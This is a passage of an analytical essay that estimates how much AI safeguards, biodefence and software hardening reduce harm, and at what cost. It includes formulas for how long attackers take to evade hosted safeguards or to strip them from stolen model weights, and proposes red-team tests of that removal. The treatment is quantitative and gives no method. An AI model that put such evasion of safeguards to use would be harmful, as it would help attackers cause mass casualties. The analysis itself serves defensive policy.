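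The developer calculates *R* three times: without the AI model, with the model but no safeguards, and with both. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without AI. Tests of the model's dangerous abilities show how far it raises that chance. To measure the safeguards, the developer pays people to get past them and records how long they take. The delay shifts the success curve:

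$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker gets answered, *Q* is how many an unhindered attacker makes per day, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent evading safeguards. An attacker who needs 30 answers at one per day and loses 20 days to evasion has the same chance of success on day 50 as an unhindered attacker has on day 30.

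For a stolen model, we can replace *E*(*r*) with the time needed to remove the safeguards. This changes the result a lot, because a customer may have to evade safeguards repeatedly, while a thief only has to remove them once. The table shows the difference using invented numbers, with hosted safeguards doubling the time an attacker needs and the thief spending one week removing the safeguards from the stolen copy.

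| Attacker gives up after | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Model without safeguards | Hosted model with safeguards | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 3% | 4.95% |
| Expected harm at $1 billion per success | | $130 million | $860 million | $390 million | $795 million |

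Without safeguards, the model adds $730 million a year. The safeguards on the stolen copy prevent $65 million of this, so

$$m = \frac{R_{\text{pre}} - R_{\text{stolen}}}{R_{\text{pre}} - R_{\text{none}}} = \frac{860 - 795}{860 - 130} \approx 9\%$$

The same calculation for the hosted model gives 64%. The "without the model" case matches the definition of *H* only if the thief still has the best model they could have had anyway.

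The 9% estimate applies only if every attacker can remove the safeguards. If only 55% can, and the others gain nothing from the stolen copy, *m* rises to about 50% (1 − 0.55 × 0.91). For weak attackers, the share who can remove the safeguards at all probably matters more than how long it takes them.

Nobody appears to have tested this version of the model. Its creators call the original a toy model, and it assumes that no outsider is both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, but a thief would try to do so. It also treats time as the only obstacle, whereas a thief may lack hardware, data or skill. The fine-tuning experiments don't show how many criminals would succeed or how many would give up, because AI researchers ran them on small models and reported steps, tokens and dollars.

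A better test would copy the red-team exercise. A developer could filter a harmless subject out of a large model, give copies to teams with the skills and budgets of different attacker classes, and record how many restore it and how long they take. This would replace the most important guess with a measurement, but it wouldn't show how much harm the restored knowledge makes possible.

### Why each attacker class needs its own value

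Stealing weights and removing safeguards both take technical skill, money and patience, so the attackers most likely to get the weights are also those whom safeguards hinder least. Averaging the safeguards' effect across all attackers obscures this.

Suppose a theft by criminals and a theft by a state would do equal harm. Criminals have a 2% annual chance of stealing the model, and the safeguards prevent half the harm if they do. The state has a 20% chance, and the safeguards prevent nothing. Adding the two chances gives 22 percentage points of risk, of which the safeguards remove

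$$2 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 0 = 1 \text{ point}$$

The average of *m*, weighted by each class's share of the risk, is only 4.5%. It is even lower if a theft by the state does more harm than a theft by criminals. The simple average is 25%, which would wrongly imply that the safeguards remove 5.5 points.

It is plausible to assume that safeguards inside the model prevent none of the harm from states. A state with its own AI companies has people who fine-tune models every day, and even the $70,000 estimate is tiny compared with the cost of stealing the weights. Gathering the missing data might take longer, though a state with a biological weapons programme may already have it.

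For other kinds of harm, the state wouldn't need to remove any safeguards. Developers design filters to leave general ability intact, so even a filter that nobody could undo wouldn't stop the state from using that ability to strengthen its economy or speed up its own AI research.

Hacking is probably a difficult case for filtering too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge in a small share of documents, such as facts about pathogens. Much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have, so a filter strict enough to prevent cyberattacks could ruin the product. The filtering experiments described here covered only biology and medicine.

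### When a state's copy leaks

A state that steals a model may lose control of it, for example through a careless contractor or a second theft. The weights could then reach groups that could never have stolen them from the developer. Once people can download the weights, no one can recall every copy.

Suppose one in ten of the state's thefts in the example above leads to a leak to criminals. That adds a 2% annual chance that criminals get the model, equal to their chance of stealing it themselves. If a leak to them does as much harm as a direct theft, the total risk rises from 22 to 24 points.

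The effect of the safeguards then depends on which version leaks. If the original file leaks, they still prevent half the harm from the leak, which is 2 of the 24 points. If the state has already removed the safeguards from the leaked copy, nobody who gets it has to remove them, and the safeguards prevent only the original 1 point. A single skilled criminal could also publish an altered copy, reducing *m* to nearly zero for thousands of people who couldn't have altered the file themselves.

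Filtering probably does the most good when the original file leaks. In the previous section's example, dangerous weights becoming public four months before an open model caught up would cause $33 billion in extra harm. With a 20% chance of theft and a 10% chance that a theft leads to a leak, the expected harm is $660 million a year, and a filter that prevented half of it would save $330 million. But if the leak came three months after the theft, only one month of the advantage would remain, and the filter would save about $80 million.

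## What does biodefence prevent, and at what cost?

If someone uses a stolen model to start an epidemic, biodefence is the last protection. It is cheap compared with the damage pandemics do, and the large American programmes would pay for themselves by preventing one or two per cent of that damage. It is far less clear how much they would prevent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a World Bank estimate that bringing health systems up to minimum international standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. The paper simply assumes 1% for an agent designed to overcome medical defences.

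### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening acts before an outbreak begins. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of known pathogens and toxins, so that customers can't simply buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Most of this screening is voluntary in the United States. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), recommends making screening compulsory for every American supplier. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* also recommends checking customers' identities and reporting those who fail.

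Neither study estimates what this would cost. Suppliers would bear much of the cost, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest tax refunds or subsidies to help them. A law could extend today's screening fairly quickly. Better screening would predict what a sequence does instead of checking it against a list, but the tools are still in development.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of attacks DNA screening would stop, but it has gaps. In 2017, Canadian researchers rebuilt the horsepox virus from DNA bought from a company that screened its orders. An attacker could also alter a sequence, find a supplier that doesn't screen or use a desktop DNA machine, and a state can make its own DNA. Screening therefore probably hinders lone individuals and small groups most. It does nothing about natural pandemics, so unlike most biodefence, it is worth its cost only if it prevents enough deliberate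 attacks.

### Noticing an outbreak early

Once people are infected, the next way to limit the harm is to detect the outbreak early. The US wastewater monitoring network covers about 42% of the population, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that it has given four to seven days' warning before a surge in patients. But the present network tests mainly for known pathogens and can't detect a novel or engineered one, so it may prevent almost no harm from the kind of attack that matters most here.

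The Harvard study proposes that, within five years, every site should sequence all the genetic material in its samples, which could reveal an unfamiliar agent. It does not give the programme's cost. The five-year budget plan from ASPR (2026), the US health department's emergency preparedness agency, gives a rough idea of the scale. The share for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which runs the wastewater network, would rise from $410 million in 2026 to $742 million in 2027, though that covers much more than wastewater.

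In an epidemic where infections double every three days, a response that starts four days earlier faces 60% fewer infections, and one that starts seven days earlier faces 80% fewer. Starting earlier lowers the final death toll only if the response then slows the spread; otherwise, nearly as many people eventually fall ill. An attacker could choose an agent with a long incubation period, which would shorten the warning time.

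### Respirators and cleaner air

Respirators work as soon as people put them on, even if nobody has identified the agent. In *The Low-Tech Plan to Patch Humanity’s Greatest Weakness* (2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie hopes to bring the price of protective equipment down to $10 per item. A respirator with a shelf life of 20 years would then cost 50 cents per person per year. Buying one for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over 20 years.

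The $10 price is a target that excludes storage and distribution. The government would also have to make and store the respirators before an outbreak, because production that starts afterwards may come too late. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan* reports that the 2021 US plan included $2.1 billion for national stockpiles and supply chains. At $10 each, the whole sum would buy 210 million respirators, too few for everyone.

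How much harm a stockpile of respirators prevents depends heavily on whether people wear them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and a respirator blocks 90% of infections when the exposed person wears one. If people wear them in half of their risky contacts, each case leads to 1.65 more, so the epidemic keeps growing, but more slowly. If they wear them in three-quarters, each case leads to 0.98 more, and the epidemic slowly shrinks.

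Cleaner indoor air needs no cooperation from the public and works before anyone knows there is an outbreak. In the example above, ventilation and air treatment that cut transmission by 30% would reduce the share of contacts that require respirators from about 74% to 58%. But each building needs its own equipment, so installation could take many years. The cost is also hard to isolate. The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022), for example, groups ventilation and sterilisation tools with detection technology and manufacturing capacity.

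An attacker would find it difficult to design an airborne agent that gets through a good respirator. But neither respirators nor clean air would do much against a disease that spreads through food, insects or sexual contact.

### Vaccines in 100 days

Vaccines arrive later than other defences. According to the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), designing and testing the first COVID-19 vaccines took 314 days, the shortest time on record. The plan aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a threat, enough doses for the United States within 130 days and enough for the world within 200.

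The value of a faster vaccine depends on how fast the disease spreads. If an outbreak starts with 1,000 cases and doubles every two weeks, it reaches about 141,000 cases by day 100. Left unchecked, it would infect most of the population well before day 314, so a vaccine ready by day 100 rather than day 314 could prevent nearly all of the harm. If infections double every three days, a single case would in theory grow to more than the world's population within 100 days. Respirators, clean air and distancing would have to hold back an epidemic like that until the vaccine was ready.

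Fast vaccines are also the most expensive item. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that the 2021 plan included $24 billion for vaccines, $12 billion for treatments and $5 billion for diagnostic tests.

COVID-19 may be a poor guide to defending against an engineered virus. Scientists could design COVID-19 vaccines within days because they had nearly 20 years of coronavirus research to draw on. The White House notes that most of the 26 virus families that infect humans are less well understood or harder to control. An attacker could choose a virus from one of those families, or alter a virus so that existing vaccines fail.

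### Do defences deter attackers?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour defences that don't depend on guessing the pathogen, because an attacker can get around a defence made for a single disease. American plans have moved in the same direction. ASPR wants to spend roughly $43 billion over five years, about 65% of its proposed total, on technologies that work against many threats or any threat.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add that strong defences could deter attacks, since attackers gain less if the target recovers quickly. If this is right, biodefence prevents more harm than its medical effects suggest. For example, if it halves the damage from each attack and also deters a quarter of attackers, it prevents 1 − (0.5 × 0.75), or about 63%, of the total damage, compared with 50% without deterrence.

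The argument is most convincing for a state that wants a particular military or political result. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may still attack even if they expect to kill only half as many, or may look for a weapon that avoids the defences. The study does not estimate how many attackers would give up.

### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the best-known attempt to turn all this into a cost per year of life saved. They assume that $250 billion would pay for a century of better human and animal health systems worldwide, or $2.5 billion a year. They base this on the World Bank's figure of $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for reaching minimum standards. The formula is

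$$\text{cost per life-year} = \frac{C}{N \times L \times R}$$

where *C* is the cost, *N* the expected number of events in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each and *R* the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. For extinction, they set *L* at about 10<sup>16</sup> life-years, roughly what 10 billion people would live through in a million years.

There is no record of human extinctions to learn from, so they estimate *N* in three ways:

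- **A survey.** Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 2% for an engineered one.
- **Laboratory risk.** An earlier study put the annual chance that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens starts a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 causes extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".
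- **Past wars and terrorism.** Attacks become rarer as they become deadlier, in a fairly regular pattern. Extending the pattern for terrorism gives a 0.0014% chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people. With one attack a year, and one in ten such disasters ending in extinction, the annual risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

| Threat | Expected events per century | Loss per event | Assumed reduction | Cost per life-year |
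|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small incident | 100 | 1–10 deaths | 20% | $25 million–$250 million |
| Larger event | 10 | 100–1,000 deaths | 20% | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 deaths | 20% | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction: survey | 0.0005–0.02 | 10<sup>16</sup> life-years | 1% | $0.13–$5 |
| Extinction: laboratory risk | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10<sup>16</sup> life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
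| Extinction: wars and terrorism | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10<sup>16</sup> life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

The cost of preventing extinction varies by a factor of more than 12,000 depending on the risk estimate alone. Even the highest of these costs is far lower than any in the top three rows, but only if we count people who haven't been born yet. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount the future by 5% a year, the survey estimate gives a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, within the $100,000 that rich countries often consider reasonable for health care. The cost is $330,000 to $16 million with the laboratory estimate, and $190,000 to $500,000 with the estimate based on wars and terrorism.

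The table also has no entry between 100,000 deaths and extinction, so it leaves out epidemics that kill millions. Suppose there are three natural pandemics a century, each killing 10 million people who would otherwise have lived another ten years. If the programme prevents 20% of these deaths, the same formula gives a cost of about $4,200 per life-year saved.

For engineered epidemics, we use Righetti's scenario of AI-assisted attacks by individuals and small groups, which has 14,000 expected deaths a year (treated here as a worldwide figure). Assuming 50 years of life lost per death, the programme costs about $18,000 per life-year if it prevents 20% of the harm and $360,000 if it prevents 1%. Whether the money is well spent depends on which percentage is closer to the truth, and neither comes from a measurement of engineered outbreaks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative assessment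 of how much the risk had been reduced by the nearly $13 billion that the US government planned for health security in 2017.

### What the critics changed

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that the model greatly overstates the value of preventing extinction by disease, because something else could still wipe humanity out later. If the total risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive for about five more centuries and not 10,000. Thorstad also thinks that spending today is unlikely to reduce risks in the distant future, so he counts only the reduction in this century. The formula becomes

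$$\text{cost per life-year} = \frac{C \times \rho}{0.01\,b \times 10^{12}}$$

where *ρ* is the total risk of extinction per century, *b* is the part that comes from biology, and 10<sup>12</sup> is the number of life-years in a century with 10 billion people.

| Source of the risk estimate | Original cost per life-year | Total risk 20% per century | Total risk 1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13–$5 | $250–$10,000 | $25–$500 |
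| Laboratory risk | $31–$1,600 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $3,000–$150,000 |
| Wars and terrorism | $18–$50 | $35,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

The survey row differs from Thorstad's own table, which gives $250 to $1,000 and $13 to $50. He uses 0.005 as the lower risk estimate, but the original has 0.0005. His $13 figure also implies a biological risk of 2% within a total risk of 1%, so the row above caps the biological risk at 1%. These corrections strengthen his case, because he compares biosecurity with global health charities that save a life-year for about $100.

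This estimate depends heavily on whether the risk of extinction is temporary. If there is even a 1% chance that it falls almost to zero after this century, the expected future is about 20 times longer than Thorstad's five centuries, and the $250 in the table falls to about $12. He discusses this possibility only briefly in the paper.

Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, also challenge the argument from future generations. They argue that other kinds of help can have lasting benefits too in standard population models, so preventing extinction doesn't automatically take priority.

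None of these objections affects the estimate for natural pandemics, which counts only deaths within the century. That estimate is therefore more useful to a government that wants to know what its spending would achieve.

### The large programmes

The White House plan values the damage from COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, including deaths and illness. If a pandemic that damaging happens every 20 years, the average loss is $800 billion a year. The last column of the table shows what share of this loss each programme would have to prevent to cover its cost.

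| Programme | Cost per year | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| One $10 respirator per American, replaced every 20 years | $0.17 billion | 0.02% |
| 2021 White House plan: $65.3 billion over 7–10 years | $6.5–$9.3 billion | 0.8–1.2% |
| Apollo Program for Biodefense | About $10 billion | 1.3% |
| ASPR plan for 2027–2029: $53.5 billion | $17.8 billion | 2.2% |

One pandemic every 20 years may be too high an estimate. The White House's own list of outbreaks since 1918 contains three that killed more than 600,000 Americans (the 1918 influenza, HIV and COVID-19), or about one every 34 years. At that rate, the break-even shares are 1.7 times as high, but still under 4% for the most expensive programme.

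Meeting such a low threshold is weak evidence of what a programme achieves. In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense claims that its 15 technology priorities, together with wider reforms, would "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030". The share prevented by societal defences would then be close to 100%, but the commission offers no model to support this claim. In 2026 it added AI as a sixteenth priority.

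Proposed spending has also far exceeded actual spending. According to Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal*, the 2021 plan sought $15 billion initially and the rest over the following decade. The 2023 request was larger, totalling $81.7 billion in IFP's breakdown by agency. The programmes in ASPR's plan received only about $6.7 billion in 2025, and the president's 2026 budget requested roughly the same.

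According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, flat funding would provide $20 billion from 2027 to 2029, which is $33.5 billion less than the agencies want. To break even, the extra money, about $11 billion a year, would have to prevent a further 1.4% of the $800 billion loss. Whether it could do so depends partly on how the agencies spend it. Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supplies at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the budget contains no cohesive plan and that agencies with competing interests would struggle to set priorities if Congress granted only part of the request.

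Unsteady funding also makes the defences less reliable. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that the wastewater network was built with emergency money and has never had a permanent budget. They propose a trust fund with contracts of five to ten years, so that companies can afford to hire staff and build equipment. Without something similar, a network that works well in the years after one pandemic may have shrunk by the next.

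## What does hardening software and infrastructure prevent, and at what cost?

Hardening means removing the flaws that attackers use to break into computers, or rebuilding software so that whole types of flaw can't occur. AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws and write fixes, but a fix only works once the people who run the software install it, and installation is still slow. Nobody appears to have measured how much any large hardening programme has reduced attacks or losses.

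### From a flaw to an installed fix

Someone first has to find a flaw and check that it is real. The software's maintainers, who are often volunteers if the code is open source, then write a fix, test it and release a new version. Finally, every organisation that uses the software has to install that version.

Finding a flaw does not by itself protect users. Releasing a fix can put those who don't install it at greater risk, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

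Suppose researchers find 80% of the flaws of a certain type, maintainers fix 90% of those, and users install 50% of the fixes before anyone attacks. The share of flaws closed in time is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 36\%$$

| Change | Share closed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Maintainers fix every flaw found | 40% |
| Researchers find every flaw | 45% |
| Users install 80% of fixes in time | 57.6% |
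| Researchers find every flaw and users install 80% of fixes in time | 72% |

Finding every flaw adds 9 percentage points, while better but still imperfect installation of updates adds 21.6. A stronger AI model for finding flaws therefore helps little on its own if most users are slow to update.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best public figures on the cost of finding and fixing flaws come from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition.

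The organisers planted 63 flaws in the software for the final. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11.

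DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be proving that a flaw exists, patching it or assessing a report about it, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. That total would cover about 2,400 tasks at $152 each, so the teams must have duplicated much of each other's work.

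Even this figure leaves out the cost of building the systems. Including just the top three prizes, which totaled $8.5 million, raises the cost to about $206,000 per patched flaw. But a team builds its system only once, and all seven finalists agreed to publish theirs, so $8,300 is a better guide to the cost of patching the next flaw.

DARPA then offered $1.4 million in prizes for using the systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws by the time the offer ended in March 2026. If DARPA paid out all the money, it spent about $17,000 per flaw. None of these figures includes the cost to users of installing the fixes.

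### Rewriting old code

Another approach is to make a whole type of flaw impossible. Programs written in the older languages C and C++ can read or write parts of memory they shouldn't, which may let an attacker crash them or run malicious code. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) attributes around 70% of security flaws in such code to memory errors. Rust, a newer language, checks for these errors before a program can run.

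IFP proposes a non-profit organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of critical open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would cost $100 million over five years, or $1 per line. The US government would provide $50–75 million and industry much of the rest.

IFP estimates that this would save about $2 billion. It assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw causes $4.8 million of damage. Removing one flaw then saves

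$$\$3{,}000 + 0.005 \times \$4.8\text{m} = \$27{,}000$$

To save $2 billion, the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory flaws. If memory flaws are 70% of all flaws, the original code must have about one flaw per thousand lines. The savings depend even more on the share of flaws that attackers exploit. If that share is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the savings fall to $400 million, which is still four times the cost.

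Both figures assume that users switch to the new versions and that attackers who lose one way in don't find another. IFP expects attackers to shift to other methods, such as tricking staff, and acknowledges that slow updating would remain a problem.

The price of $1 per line looked ambitious in 2025 but now seems realistic. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Like C, Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for around $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. At $400,000 each, they would have cost about seven times as much.

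Translating 100 million lines at Bun's price would cost $31 million. IFP expects to spend about 70% of its budget on expert staff, which leaves $30 million, slightly less than that. The staff would still have to choose the code, review the results and persuade people to use them.

Bun was also an unusually good candidate for translation. Its tests make over a million checks, and because they are written in a different language from Bun, Sumner could reuse them to compare the old and new versions. A small library maintained by one volunteer may have very few tests, and someone would have to write more before trusting a translation.

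Even with those tests, the port introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. About 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's usual guarantees don't fully apply, and Bun still depends on libraries written in C and C++. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model he used. The $165,000 excludes his own time.

The Ladybird web browser is a second, smaller example. Willison (2026) quotes its developer as saying that AI helped produce about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, work that would have taken months by hand. That code also had extensive tests, so neither project gives much evidence about the cost of translating poorly tested code.

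IFP reports that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of the security flaws in Android, Google's phone operating system, over six years. This is encouraging, but the share could have fallen because there were fewer memory errors or because there were more flaws of other kinds. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, memory errors fell by 90% and total flaws by about two-thirds. If the total stayed the same, other flaws more than tripled. Either way, the figures don't show how many attacks the change prevented.

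### Early access for defenders

Developers can also let defenders use a powerful model before attackers have anything similar. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic said the main limit was now verifying, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

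Its public count of flaws in open-source software supports this. Openwall (2026), a security project, copied the count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives a later one.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

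Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down because they need more time to design fixes.

The number of patches may be higher, since Anthropic can count only those it knows about. The table also leaves out the partners' own products, which they can usually patch without waiting for a volunteer. But it also excludes flaws that Anthropic has found and not yet reported. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's full list about five months into the project and found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had been fixed. Some of the others may not be real flaws.

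In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also criticises Anthropic for withholding details that would let outsiders check its claims.

Early access could still prevent a great deal of harm if a thief later steals the model. In the earlier example of an attack on power grids, the thief needed three months to prepare and defenders needed six months for repairs. If the defenders had started four months before the theft, they would have finished two months after it, in time to stop the attack. But this assumes they can install the repairs as planned. A thief with the same model could probably rediscover many of the flaws not yet fixed.

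Wider access also creates more opportunities for misuse. *Who Pays?*, Emma Surnow's 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, mentions reports that unauthorised people have used Mythos. By then, Anthropic had expanded access to about 200 organisations.

### Slow installation

Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official from ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, as telling reporters at the AI Cyber Challenge final that health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Surnow reports that the time attackers take to use a flaw after its public disclosure fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

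A simple model relates the 50% installation rate in the first example to the delay in installing a fix. If organisations install the fix at a constant rate, with an average delay of *D* days, the share protected after *t* days is $1 - e^{-t/D}$.

| Attacks begin after | Protected, 75-day average delay | Protected, 491-day average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 2% | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 33% | 6% |
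| 180 days | 91% | 31% |

Half of users would be protected only if attackers waited 52 days in an ordinary sector and 340 days in health care. The top row is probably too pessimistic as an average across all flaws, because attackers never use most flaws and organisations tend to install urgent fixes first. But the assumption that half of users install a fix in time looks optimistic for flaws that attackers exploit quickly.

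IFP notes that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because operators fear that updates will cause compatibility problems or disrupt a stable system. A hospital may have to test an update on each type of machine before installing it. If the manufacturer no longer provides updates, the hospital has to replace the machine or disconnect it from the network, and either can cost far more than an update.

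Installation can also be the most expensive step, because every user has to pay for it. Suppose 10,000 organisations each spend two hours of staff time, at $75 an hour, installing a fix that cost $8,300 to find and write. Installation then costs $1.5 million, about 180 times as much as the fix. These numbers are invented. Nobody seems to have published a real cost per installed fix, and the costs would be hard to add up because they are spread across the budgets of thousands of organisations.

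Software that updates automatically avoids much of this delay and expense. In July 2026, Willison found the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Sumner had merged the new code only two months earlier, and it wasn't yet in a regular release of Bun.

### How large are the losses?

To convert a share of harm prevented into dollars, we need the baseline harm (*B*), which here is the annual cost of ordinary cybercrime. Published estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars.

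One of the most widely quoted figures for the cost of cybercrime is a forecast of $10.5 trillion for 2025 from Cybersecurity Ventures. It includes indirect effects such as lost investor confidence, and its publisher describes it as "a call to action". An older estimate by CSIS and the security company McAfee put losses at $600 billion a year (Gross, 2018, *The Cost of Cybercrime*).

In a 2024 online answer, Luca Righetti examined trillion-dollar estimates of the cost of cybercrime. He gave little weight to the security company eSentire's estimate of more than $3 trillion because it had no public method. Another study estimated $1.5 trillion, but over half of that came from illegal online markets, which most people wouldn't call cybercrime. It also counted each stolen personal record as a $200 loss. Righetti's own rough estimate was $30 billion to $300 billion.

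He has since revised that range upwards. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates and arrives at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It also examines three models that RAND published in 2018, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two estimate what attacks could destroy, without accounting for how likely the attacks are. The third takes the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually severe, and applies it to whole industries.

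Their own estimate relies mainly on surveys, because most victims never report a crime to the authorities.

| Part | Basis | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct losses of individuals | Survey of about 10,000 American adults | $200 billion |
| Direct losses and response costs of businesses and institutions | Survey of 2,180 British businesses | $200 billion |
| Other spending on defence | Half of global spending on cybersecurity | $100 billion |

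For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues started with the 43% of British firms that had a breach or attack in the past year. Of these, 16% suffered some harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That averages $726 across all firms, including those that lost nothing. They tripled this to allow for other incidents, then scaled it up to all British employers, the public sector and finally the world economy. The tripling is a subjective judgement, and the survey included few very large companies, whose losses could change the average considerably.

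The figure for individuals may be too low. The survey covered six types of crime, which Lukosiute and colleagues treated as 30% of all cybercrime against individuals. They also found the share had fallen to 14% by 2024 as investment scams grew. Using 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the total to $740 billion, still within their range.

Hardening can't prevent most of this total. Bank and card fraud made up 78% of the losses that the American survey measured, while extortion, including ransomware, made up less than 2%. A software patch doesn't stop someone from sending money to a fraudster, though it may stop a thief from stealing the personal details that make some frauds possible. Better software wouldn't automatically prevent organisations' spending on defence either. I would therefore use the $200 billion for businesses and institutions as an upper limit on *B*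 for hardening, and a generous one, because some of it comes from attacks that begin with a tricked employee or a stolen password.

### Who bears the losses?

A single attack can cost a large company $1 billion or more. Surnow cites the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. She also cites a data breach after which the credit company Equifax had to spend at least $1 billion on court-ordered security improvements, on top of legal settlements. Wealthy companies attract criminals because they can pay more, but they can also afford better protection.

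Surnow expects small firms and firms outside the United States to suffer the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks. Early access to Mythos has gone mainly to large multinational companies, and the White House has tried to stop foreign firms from using it. Small firms may also lack the staff and money to use such a model even if they can get it. Her prediction is plausible, but she doesn't estimate how the losses will be divided.

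If she is right, programmes like Glasswing mostly help organisations that were already well protected, and hardening prevents less harm than one would expect from the number of flaws found. Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted intermediaries could scan small firms' networks without giving the firms direct access to the model. The scans would find flaws, but a small firm might still need help installing the fixes.

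### From closed flaws to prevented losses

Closing 36% of flaws doesn't necessarily prevent 36% of losses. Suppose an organisation's software has ten flaws, and any one of them would let an attacker in. If each has an independent 36% chance of being closed in time, the chance that all ten are closed is about 1 in 27,000. That rises to about 1 in 250 if each flaw's chance is 57.6%, and to about 3 in 5 if it is 95%. Real attackers often have to get through several layers of defence, as in SaferAI's models, so partial repairs can help more than this example suggests.

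A criminal who scans the internet for a single known flaw is easier to stop than a state that will keep looking for another way in, because every organisation that has fixed the flaw is safe from that attack. The criminal may attack someone else, but has fewer victims to choose from. The societal share prevented is therefore probably much higher for opportunistic criminals than for states. The accounting equation uses a single *r* for each kind of harm, so it overstates the protection against states if that *r* comes from data on ordinary crime.

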